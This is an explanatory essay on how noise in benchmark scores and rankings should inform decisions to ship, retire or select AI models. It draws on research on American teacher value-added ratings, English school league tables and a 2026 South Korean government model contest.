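# Making high-stakes deployment decisions about AI models from noisy evaluation rankings

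## How teachers and AI models are scored, and the decisions that follow

Companies and governments release, withdraw and choose AI models partly on the basis of test scores, and every score contains error. Different questions, another grader or a second run of the same test would have produced a somewhat different score. American education researchers spent about two decades studying a closely related problem, after school districts began rating teachers by their pupils' test results and using the ratings in decisions about pay, tenure and dismissal. Decisions in both fields are high-stakes, meaning that their consequences are large or hard to reverse. The fields also differ in important ways, so applying any conclusion about teachers to AI models relies on analogy.

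In August 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT cut one of the four teams left in its project to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other products can run. Motif Technologies, a start-up, went out with 65.8 points out of 100, only 3.2 points behind LG AI Research, which stayed in with 69.0. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, each surviving team gets to use graphics processors that would cost about 40 billion won to rent for six months.

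Benchmarks counted for 40 of the points, a panel of experts for 35 and users for 25. After Motif objected, the ministry published every team's marks, which 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, set out in full:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
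| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif led LG by 4.0 points on the benchmarks but trailed by 2.4 points in the expert scores and 4.8 in the user scores. The user scores had the largest effect on the ranking despite having the smallest official weight, because they were the most spread out. Based on the published scores, Motif would have narrowly beaten LG and stayed in if benchmarks had counted for 55 points and the other two parts had been reduced proportionally.

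The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, called the gaps in all three parts very small. People's judgments supplied 60 of the 100 points, but the press reports of the marks give no margin of error. The judges were ten outside experts, 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). The marks alone are not enough to tell whether ten other experts and 49 other start-up heads would have kept the same three teams.

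In its complaint, Motif asked for the experts' criteria and reasons, and asked whether users had known whose model they were trying (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the companies beforehand, and promised a ruling within 15 days. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months.

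### Scores, ranks, benchmarks and judges

A score is the number a test assigns to a model, and a rank is the model's position in the sorted list of scores. A ranking leaves out the size of the gaps between scores. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the international part of the Korean benchmark score, Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif led Upstage by ten points and Upstage led SK Telecom by two, but each gap counts as one place in a ranking.

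A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The index just mentioned combines nine benchmarks, which range from difficult science questions to coding and using tools in a banking job (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). According to the same article, LG had the highest benchmark score in the contest's first round, 33.6 out of 40, but later came last of the four on this index. Some of that fall may be noise, but the tests and the models also changed between the rounds, so it should not all be attributed to noise.

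Some tasks have an answer key, but others, such as writing a useful summary, need someone to judge the output. In the Korean contest, people gave the expert and user marks. Many evaluations now use an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs or picks the better of two. An AI judge is cheaper than a human panel and can grade thousands of answers, but it makes errors of its own.

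The last term, setup, means everything around a model during a test, including the prompts, the tools it may use, the agent software that runs it step by step, and the computing budget. A model with a web browser and ten attempts will often outscore the same model with no browser and only one attempt. A score therefore measures a model and its setup together, even when the leaderboard shows only the model's name.

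### How American districts came to rate teachers by test scores

Ranking teachers by their pupils' raw results would mostly reward those who teach pupils already doing well. A value-added model is a statistical attempt to get around this. It estimates a teacher's contribution to pupils' test results after allowing for the pupils' earlier scores and sometimes their background. In its simplest form:

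pupil's score this year = prediction from earlier scores + teacher effect + error

Suppose pupils across a district who scored 60 last year typically score 62 this year, and one teacher's class of 25 such pupils averages 65. The model attributes the extra three points to the teacher. Districts' versions also adjust for factors such as poverty, language and special educational needs, but *Value-Added Modeling*, a research review by Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), concludes that earlier scores are by far the most important adjustment. Last year's score is meant to stand in, roughly, for everything that had shaped the pupil up to then.

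The three points are an estimate of the teacher's effect, but Koedel and colleagues explain that they also include the effects of whatever the school did for the class, any ability the earlier scores failed to capture, and chance, which averages out poorly in a group of 25. If parents respond to a weak teacher by helping more at home, their help raises the teacher's rating. There is a large literature on the separate question of how much of a typical rating is noise.

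*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses value-added models as an example of measuring by proxy. Nobody can observe a teacher's effectiveness directly, so the modeller picks something observable, here the change in test scores, and assumes that it tracks effectiveness. The paper sets out the assumptions behind EVAAS, a commercial system sold by the software company SAS, including that test scores fully capture effectiveness and that a pupil's score depends only on present and past teachers. More data can make the estimate more precise, but either assumption could still be false. The same reasoning applies to benchmarks, though this extends the paper's argument. A model's skill at customer service can't be observed directly either, and the percentage of tasks it solves is a proxy for that skill.

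Districts took up these estimates quickly. Loewus (2017), in *Are States Changing Course on Teacher Evaluation?*, traces the spread to 2009, when a report called *The Widget Effect* found that schools rated 99 percent of teachers satisfactory. A rating that nearly everyone passes is useless for telling teachers apart, and test data looked like a remedy. Later that year the Obama administration launched Race to the Top, a competition for federal grants that rewarded states for using pupils' test data in teacher evaluations. From 2011 the administration also offered states relief from an unpopular federal education law in return for similar commitments. The number of states using measures of pupils' progress in evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 by the end of 2015.

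States attached different consequences to the ratings. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), which favours test-based evaluation, counted 23 states in 2015 that made districts consider performance in tenure decisions. Education Week (2015) reported that NCTQ also counted 28 states where an "ineffective" rating made a teacher eligible for dismissal. Fewer states tied ratings to pay. Hallgren, James-Burdumy and Perez-Johnson found in *State Requirements for Teacher Evaluation Policies Promoted by Race to the Top* that six states' policies used the results for annual raises and five for performance pay.

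Washington, DC, was one of two districts that went further than most. Its system, IMPACT, combined value-added estimates with classroom observations and other measures. According to Koedel and colleagues, the district dismissed teachers immediately after one "ineffective" rating or two consecutive "minimally effective" ratings, and paid bonuses to those rated "highly effective." Value-added made up half of the combined rating at first and 35 percent from 2013–14.

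In 2012 Houston's school district, which used EVAAS, made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The details come from Smith (2017), the federal magistrate judge's opinion in the teachers' lawsuit, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*. The district made some allowance for noise by dividing each teacher's score by its standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data of the same kind would give) before sorting teachers into five ratings. But the teachers could not check the calculation, because SAS kept the method secret.

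The policy began to decline almost as soon as it peaked. A federal law passed in December 2015 returned control of teacher evaluation to the states, and by 2019 the number of states requiring evaluations to include measures of pupils' progress had fallen to 34 (Education Week, 2019).

### Shipping, retiring and selecting a model

For AI models, "acting on the ranking" covers three decisions, which differ in who makes them and how easy they are to undo.

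A developer deciding whether to ship (release) a new model can usually keep the current model in place, train for longer, or release a different checkpoint (a saved copy from another stage of training) instead. How reversible a release is depends on its form. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can take the model down the same day, though it cannot undo any harm done in the meantime. It cannot recall copies that others have downloaded if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

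Retiring a model means withdrawing it from use. The provider again makes this decision, usually to replace the model with a successor it has already tested. It can bring the old model back as long as it keeps the weights, so the decision seems low-stakes to the provider. It may seem more serious to customers, who have fitted their prompts and software to the old model's behaviour and must now test everything again on a timetable they did not choose.

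Selecting means that a buyer, such as a hospital, a software firm or a ministry, picks one of several available models for a job. A firm whose software works with several suppliers can switch in an afternoon, but a long contract or a custom-built system makes the choice hard to reverse. The choice in the Korean contest is fairly hard to reverse, because the winners get computing power for months and a team without it may struggle to catch up.

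In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States how much benchmark scores affect such decisions, for *More than Marketing?* (2024). Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. In academic research, a better score could be enough by itself, and one team leader said that a method that failed to beat the benchmark would not get published. People who had to release a model to users were much warier. A software developer said, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. A research scientist who worked on products got nervous when colleagues called a model launchable because of a benchmark result.

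Low scores were more likely to stop a model than high scores were to get one approved. After a drop, a team could look for the bug or swap in another checkpoint before release, and one engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A good result mostly led to further testing. This makes sense if a benchmark covers only some of what a job requires, because failing one requirement can be enough to rule a model out, while a model that passes may still fail the others.

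The study is small and now dated. The researchers recruited through their own networks, referrals and social media, and participants may have described their decisions as more orderly than they were. The interview coding also slightly complicates the finding that benchmark results were "rarely decisive". Ten coded passages describe a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 describe a result that influenced the decision, and two describe a result that had no influence. These counts are of passages rather than people, but they suggest that the finding was truer of product launches than of benchmark use in general.

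The first round of the Korean contest, in January 2026, fits the same lopsided pattern. Digital Today reported that NC AI was eliminated after a low benchmark score, while Naver Cloud was eliminated despite clearing the benchmark threshold, because its model failed the ministry's test of independent, home-grown development. In both rounds the ministry also added the marks from benchmarks, experts and users into one total, so a high benchmark score could in principle make up for weak marks elsewhere, although Motif's benchmark lead in the second round was too small to do so.

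### How far the comparison carries

Set side by side, the two systems line up like this:

| In schools | With AI models |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Model, with its setup |
| Pupils in a class | Tasks in a benchmark |
| Pupils' earlier scores | Difficulty of the tasks |
| School year | Test run |
| Replacement teacher | Replacement model |
| Dismissal, tenure, bonus | Retiring, shipping, selecting |

Neither Koedel and colleagues nor Hardy and colleagues draw this comparison, and it doesn't hold in several respects. Most of the differences favour the people who test models.

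A district that doubts a teacher's rating must wait a year for another class, but a laboratory can often retest a model overnight, at a small cost compared with training it. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks. That takes new tasks, which are also easier to get than new pupils.

Two models can also take exactly the same test. Teachers all have different pupils, which is why the value-added equation includes a prediction term. When models A and B attempt the same task, its difficulty affects both scores, and subtracting B's score from A's cancels it out, leaving the difference between the models plus error. This advantage disappears when the models do different work, as when each serves its own customers. Comparing them is then similar to comparing teachers with unequal classes.

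A district that dismisses a teacher seldom knows who the replacement will be, so it has to assume an average new teacher. A company can usually test a new model on the old model's work before retiring the old one. But a poor teacher affects one classroom at a time, while a provider that releases the wrong model may give it to all its users on the same day.

However, an AI model's score can go out of date more suddenly than a teacher's. Teachers change slowly, and the person a district rated in June is recognisably the one who returns in September. An AI provider can put a new version behind the same product name, rewrite the model's hidden instructions, or cut its computing budget, all without telling anyone. A buyer may then be relying on a careful and precise score for a model that the provider no longer sells.

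## How much of a score is noise

Test theory, the branch of statistics behind school exams, treats every score as the sum of two parts:

measured score = true value + error

The true value is the average that a teacher or a model would get over endless repetitions of the same kind of test, with different questions, on different days and in different runs. The error is the gap between that average and the one result somebody actually has. Nobody can separate the two in a single score, but it is possible to separate them in the variation among many scores. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variances (the squares of the typical spreads) add up:

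variance of measured scores = variance of true values + variance of errors

Reliability is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the measured scores. It ranges from 0, where the differences between scores are all noise, to 1, where they are all real. You can estimate it by measuring the same group twice. For example, if teachers are rated in two different years, each teacher's two ratings share a true value but have separate errors, so the correlation between the years equals the reliability if both years are equally noisy.

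The "true" value includes any error that repeats in every run. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on five tasks, a model that solves them correctly loses the same five marks each time, so rerunning the benchmark won't expose the mistake. A highly reliable test gives consistent scores, but those scores can still be wrong.

### Where the error comes from

The main sources of error in the two fields correspond roughly as follows. The parallels are an analogy, not a finding of any study below.

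| Teacher ratings | Model scores | What averages the error out |
|---|---|---|
| Few pupils | Few tasks | More pupils or tasks |
| Pupils' good and bad days | Different answers on different runs | Repeated testing |
| One-off events that affect a whole class | One prompt wording for the whole test | More school years, or more wordings |

The most obvious source of noise is a small sample. McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, calculated standard errors for maths teachers in Florida, on a scale where pupils' scores have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1. In the estimates that adjusted for pupils' recorded background, an elementary teacher's rating had a standard error of about 0.5 with fewer than five tested pupils and about 0.12 with 20 or more. For middle school teachers with 20 or more pupils, it was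 about 0.08, because they teach several classes a day and so have more pupils. Some well-known AI benchmarks are small too. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, has fewer than 100 (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

Pupils' scores also vary because they have good and bad days, but publishers of school tests tend to leave this variation out of their error estimates. They usually divide one sitting of a test into parts and compare the results, which detects luck with the questions but misses anything that affects the whole sitting, such as a fever. *Measuring Test Measurement Error* (Boyd, Lankford and colleagues, 2012) instead compared pupils' results across several grades in New York City, and estimated that the total error was more than twice what the publisher reported.

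An AI model can also answer the same question differently each time, because it normally picks its words partly at random. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two kinds of agent software and collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

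One-off classroom events, such as a disruptive pupil or a test that happened to cover what the teacher had stressed, affect the whole class, so a bigger class doesn't average them out. Prompt wording is probably the closest equivalent in AI testing. A tester usually chooses one format for the whole benchmark, and if that format happens to suit one model better than another, adding tasks in the same format won't remove the advantage. Wang lists prompt formatting as a source of noise, along with the method of extracting the final answer from the model's output.

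Testers can try several wordings of a question, but the paraphrases don't count as independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all the paraphrases of a question as a single unit. The paper also cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, a reported standard error of 1.0 point should be between about 1.7 and 2.5 points.

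### How noisy the Florida ratings were

McCaffrey and colleagues studied elementary and middle school maths teachers in five Florida districts, each with at least 100,000 pupils, from the 2000–01 school year to 2004–05. They dropped teachers with fewer than 15 pupils in a year, because those ratings were too imprecise to be useful. They rated the remaining teachers separately for each year, using three versions of the value-added model, and compared one year's ratings with the next.

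The correlations were about 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers and 0.3 to 0.7 for middle school teachers. The journal version of the study, *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (2009), attributes roughly 30 to 60 percent of the variation in ratings to noise in pupils' test scores. Lasting differences between teachers made up about half of the remainder in elementary schools and about 70 percent in middle schools. For example, if noise accounts for 40 percent of the variation in elementary teachers' ratings, lasting differences account for about 30 percent.

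The other 30 percent in that example comes from whatever changed between one year and the next, including the one-off events above and any real change in the teaching. Whether it counts as noise depends on the decision. It may be relevant to a bonus for last year's work, but a tenure decision is about the years to come, so only the lasting part is useful. McCaffrey and colleagues calculated both. For elementary teachers in Dade County, one version of the value-added model gave ratings in which 76 percent of the variation was something other than sampling error, but only 44 percent was lasting. (They call the larger figure "reliability" and the smaller one "stability". The smaller one corresponds to reliability as defined above.)

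Low reliability causes a lot of movement in the rankings. About a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were in the top fifth again the next, and about a tenth had dropped to the bottom fifth. The pattern for teachers who started in the bottom fifth was nearly the mirror image. These figures come from the noisiest of the three versions, so the others would probably have shown somewhat less movement. McCaffrey and colleagues also calculated how much movement to expect at a given reliability if ratings follow a bell curve. The table shows where teachers from the bottom fifth would land a year later, with a row added for pure noise:

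| Reliability | Bottom fifth again | Second | Third | Fourth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 26% | 12% | 5% | 1% |

Averaging several years of data raised the lasting share of the variation. Across the districts and versions, that share averaged 0.29 for elementary teachers with one year of data, 0.45 with two and about 0.55 with three. For middle school teachers, it rose from 0.39 to 0.56 and then to about 0.66. The gains get smaller with each extra year, and a long average can also hide a real improvement or decline.

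The version with the steadiest ratings may not have been the best. It adjusted for a single earlier test score, and McCaffrey and colleagues suspected that this missed some differences between pupils. A teacher who gets the stronger pupils every year would then get a high rating every year. Like the faulty answer key, this error repeats, so it raises the year-to-year correlation just as a lasting difference between teachers would.

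The study also defends the ratings on the grounds that performance measures in other jobs are no steadier. In earlier research, baseball players' batting averages had year-to-year correlations of 0.32 to 0.48, and insurance agents' monthly sales had correlations of 0.22 to 0.63, yet employers routinely base pay on such measures. The comparison is fair with respect to noise, but an insurer that pays commission on a lucky sale has still made the sale, whereas a district that pays for a lucky rating may have received nothing extra.

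Later research on schools found similar instability. *Value-added scores show limited stability over time in primary school* (Emslander, Levy and colleagues, 2022) compared the 2017 and 2019 scores of 151 primary schools in Luxembourg and found correlations of 0.34 for mathematics and 0.37 for language. It also cites a study of English primary schools by Perry, in which the correlation was about 0.6 for scores one year apart, 0.45 for two years and 0.35 for three. Independent yearly noise alone would lower all three correlations by the same amount, so the steady decline suggests that the schools, or the pupils they took in, were also changing.

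### The standard error of a benchmark score

Suppose a model solves 396 of 500 tasks, or 79.2 percent. For tasks marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 75.6 to 82.8 percent. Because the number of tasks is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

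If the model attempts each task once, the 1.8 points include both luck in the choice of tasks and luck in the run. Repeated runs reduce only the luck in the run. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. Compared with a single attempt, two attempts per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, in the SWE-bench data, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

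Turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, may not make a score less noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it can make the result depend more on which questions the tester happened to choose. At zero temperature, a model with a 60 percent chance of getting a true-or-false question right will get it right every time, and one with a 40 percent chance will always get it wrong. The randomness between runs disappears, but the differences between questions grow. On the CRUXEval benchmark, Wang found about the same total noise at a low and a high temperature.

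The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French may well fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this using real results, the standard error was 1.9 times the simple estimate. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times the simple estimate.

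### Why comparing models task by task helps

Suppose a second model solves 386 of the tasks, or 77.2 percent. If the two models had faced separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard errors of their scores would be about 1.8 and 1.9 points, and the standard error of the gap would be √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points.

But the models faced the same tasks, and most of these cannot separate them, because both models succeeded or both failed. Say the outcomes differ on 10 percent of the tasks, which is 50, and the first model solved 30 of those while the second solved the other 20. All the evidence about which model is better lies in that split of 30 to 20. If each task counts as +1 when only the first model solves it, −1 when only the second does and 0 otherwise, the variance of these numbers is about 0.10. The standard error of the gap is then

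√(0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. This is a paired comparison, and it is more precise because the difficulty of the shared tasks cancels out. The 2-point gap is still too small to rule out chance. At the usual 95 percent standard, the gap would have to be about 2.8 points in the paired comparison, or 5.0 points if the models had faced separate tasks.

Two models that disagree on only 10 percent of the tasks are more alike than most. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. By that rule, the figure here would be 1.8 points instead of 1.4. Combining pairing with repeated runs can improve precision much more. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang calculates that the gap must be 11 points to pass the 95 percent test without pairing, 8 points with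 pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many runs.

Miller invented two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how this can change a decision. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, while Dreadnought leads by larger margins on two others, 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. MATH has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval has only 164 and MGSM's questions come in groups of translations. When the analysis uses pairing and accounts for those groups, only Galleon's lead on MATH is unlikely to be due to chance. Miller also calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true 3-point gap 80 percent of the time.

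### Reliability depends on who is compared

A paired error of 1.4 points combines the error specific to each of two models, about 1.0 point each (√(1.0² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.4). The rest of the 1.8 points is error that the models share because they were tested on the same tasks. Shared error moves all the scores up or down together without changing their order, so only the 1.0 point specific to each model affects the ranking.

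Two groups of models could both have this error. One might mix old and new models of all sizes, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 15 points. The other might contain only close rivals, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| | Mixed group | Close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 15² = 225 | 1.5² = 2.25 |
| Variance of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability | 225 / 226 ≈ 0.996 | 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 0.69 |

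The benchmark and its error are the same in both columns, but the reliability is nearly perfect for the mixed group and mediocre for the close rivals. Deployment decisions usually involve close rivals, because a model that is 30 points behind can be rejected without a careful test. So a developer who reports that a benchmark is highly reliable should also say which models were used to calculate the reliability.

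Some evidence suggests that this ratio matters for real decisions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examines how well developers can use small experiments to make choices about large models, with results from 30 benchmarks and 375 models. Decisions were more reliable when they relied on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise. Removing a benchmark's noisiest subtasks also helped, even though it left less data.

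### Shrinkage

Suppose one of the closely matched models scores 3 points above the group's average. Its true lead is probably smaller, because noise is more likely to have raised a high score than lowered it. The less reliable the scores are, the smaller the true lead is likely to be.

Before the test, the best guess about any model in the group is the group average, and that guess has a typical error of 1.5 points. The model's own score has a typical error of 1.0. The best way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one divided by its variance, which gives the average a weight of 1/2.25, or 0.44, and the score a weight of 1. The score's share of the total weight is 1/1.44, or 0.69, which is the same as the reliability. This leads to the formula for shrinkage:

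estimated true value = group average + reliability × (measured score − group average)

The expected true lead is 0.69 × 3, or about 2.1 points, and the other 0.9 is probably luck. The estimate has a typical error of 0.83 points, compared with 1.0 for the raw score. In the mixed group, the same formula reduces a 3-point lead by only about a hundredth of a point. The highest score in a group gets the largest downward correction. This counters the winner's curse, the tendency of the top measured score to overstate the winner's true performance.

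Shrinkage affects models with little data the most. If a model 3 points above the average had attempted only 100 tasks instead of 500, the variance of its error would be 5 instead of 1. Its reliability would fall to 0.31 and its expected true lead to 0.9 points. Shrinkage leaves the order of models unchanged when they have all taken the same test, but it can change which model ranks first if some have much less data than others.

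McCaffrey and colleagues warned that teachers with few tested pupils turn up too often at both ends of a ranking, so a district that rewards the top and penalises the bottom will often just be picking out teachers with small classes. Shrinkage moves those teachers' scores toward the middle, but it also makes an outstanding teacher with six pupils look ordinary until more data come in.

The formula assumes that true values roughly follow a bell curve and that someone has made a sensible choice of which models count as close rivals. If a new model is built in a completely different way, the average of the older ones may be a poor first guess, and pulling its score toward that average could make the estimate worse.

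### The fixed benchmark and the wider population of tasks

The calculations so far treat the 500 tasks as a sample from a much larger supply of similar ones. This is a choice, and Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to make it explicit. Their report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

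Suppose the two models in the earlier example each give the same answers every time they are run. The first then beats the second by exactly 2 points in benchmark accuracy, with no uncertainty. The gap in generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 1.4 points, because another 500 tasks might have favoured the second model. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, Keller and colleagues tested their methods on results from 22 leading models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of tasks.

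The standard formula overstates the uncertainty in a score if evaluators care only about the fixed benchmark. If they want to generalize to other tasks, rerunning the same tasks and reporting how much the total varies understates it, and Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench for doing this. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. It produces narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but makes more assumptions about the data.

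For deployment decisions, the right target is nearly always a model's performance on the wider population of tasks, because customers will submit tasks other than the benchmark's own 500. But that population contains only tasks like those in the benchmark. A hospital that wants summaries of its patients' notes learns little from a precise estimate of how a model would do on more science questions, and no standard error accounts for the difference between the two kinds of task.

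### When the average hides inconsistency

Averaging over many runs gives a more precise score, but it hides how often a model answers the same question differently. Customers encounter this variation when they use the product, even though testers treat it as noise.

Two models can both solve 97 percent of tasks on average even if one always fails on the same 3 percent and the other fails at random. If each attempts every task four times, the first gets all four attempts right on 97 percent of tasks, but the second does so on only about 89 percent (0.97⁴). NIST gives a real example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. A set of models averaged about 83 percent both on questions about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on any given question were fairly consistent for the table questions but varied more for the logic questions.

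Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, built a benchmark to measure this. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Yet all five could solve every family at least some of the time, so what they lacked was consistency and not ability. (Kelly and colleagues call this consistency "reliability", which is a different meaning from the ratio of variances used above.)

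The questions are easy, but the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so failures are probably more common on this benchmark than in everyday use. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a buyer who needs only text may see a smaller drop.

How much the drop matters depends on whether someone checks the work. A programmer who reads every answer and can ask again loses little when a model fails occasionally and at random. A company that lets the same model process invoices unattended may do better with a model that has a slightly lower average score but fails only on kinds of invoice the company can identify in advance and give to a person.

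## Why close rankings are unstable and the top score is too high

A 95 percent interval gives a plausible range for one model's true score. Someone who picks the top model on a leaderboard wants to know whether any other model is really better, and separate intervals are a poor guide to that.

People often compare two models by checking whether their 95 percent intervals overlap, but this check can miss a statistically significant difference. Suppose the models faced separate sets of tasks and each score has a standard error of 1 point. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 3.9 points. But the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, so a gap of 2.8 passes the usual 95 percent test. Goldstein (2014), in *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation*, advises drawing the intervals at about 0.7 times their usual length if readers will use overlap to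 compare two schools.

The leader's 95 percent interval is also more likely to be too high, because the leader was selected for its high score. If you pick a model before seeing the results, its interval will lie entirely above its true score only 2.5 percent of the time. Among ten equally good models with independent errors, the chance that at least one interval lies too high is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent, and whenever this happens the leader's interval is one of them. The leader's interval is therefore too high about nine times as often as the interval of a model picked in advance.

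*The Leaderboard Lottery* estimates that, on data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking of language models), the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the task.

When a ranking puts the wrong model first, that model may still be nearly as good as the best one. In *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with true scores of 50.0 and 50.5 percent on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The worse model came first in 43 percent of the simulated tests. Choosing by rank would have been only slightly better than choosing at random, but the worse model's true score was only half a percentage point lower.

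Small errors move models many places when their true scores are close together. If 20 models have true scores 0.1 points apart, one lucky point can lift a model about ten places, but it wouldn't change the order if the scores were 5 points apart. A bigger benchmark helps, but it may not be enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports that MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test of knowledge and reasoning, could not settle the order in four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models. That rose to six pairs when the analysis allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

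### School league tables and confidence sets for ranks

Statisticians met this problem in England, where the government publishes annual league tables of schools. Goldstein's review includes value-added estimates for 266 secondary schools, with a typical year group of 190 pupils. For about half the schools, the 95 percent interval included the average, so the data could not show whether those schools were above or below it.

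Parents who use the tables to choose a school have a harder problem, because they need a forecast. The latest results come from pupils who have just left, while their own child will take the exams five or six years later. Leckie and Goldstein estimated how well one year group's results predict those of a later one, and used this to forecast the rankings of 19 schools in Bristol. All 19 intervals overlapped. They also took three of the schools and calculated the chance that each would turn out to be the best of the three:

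| School | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| O | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| N | 23% | 32% | 45% |

School G is the most likely of the three to do best, but it is still more likely than not that one of the other two will beat it. Goldstein thought that people without statistical training would understand displays like this, and that publishers who leave out the uncertainty deprive readers of information they are entitled to. He did not want to abolish the tables, but he thought rankings were best used for screening, to suggest where there may be a problem worth investigating.

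A buyer of AI models is better off than these parents in one way, because a model with fixed weights stays the same, while a school gets new pupils and teachers over five years. The forecast is still uncertain if the buyer's tasks will change or the provider may replace the model.

Later work gave ranks their own confidence intervals. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build them from comparisons between pairs. Suppose that, out of ten models, two are clearly better than model C and five are clearly worse, while the data cannot separate C from the other two. Then C's true rank can be no higher than third and no lower than fifth:

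highest plausible rank = 1 + number of models clearly better = 1 + 2 = 3

lowest plausible rank = number of models − number clearly worse = 10 − 5 = 5

Testing each pair of models at the usual 5 percent false alarm rate is not enough to show that one is clearly better. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, the tests would produce about two false differences on average. The method therefore sets a stricter standard for each pair, so that all the intervals are correct at once 95 percent of the time.

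Some rankings are reliable. Mogstad and colleagues found that the data show fairly clearly which countries do best and worst in reading, mathematics and science. They also ranked parts of the United States by how far children rise above their parents' incomes. The intervals were narrow for the 50 most populous areas, but the ranking became much less informative when they included all areas or divided the country more finely, because smaller areas have less data and a longer list has more close neighbours. Similarly, adding many entries to a leaderboard creates more close neighbours, and splitting its results into narrow categories leaves less data for each score.

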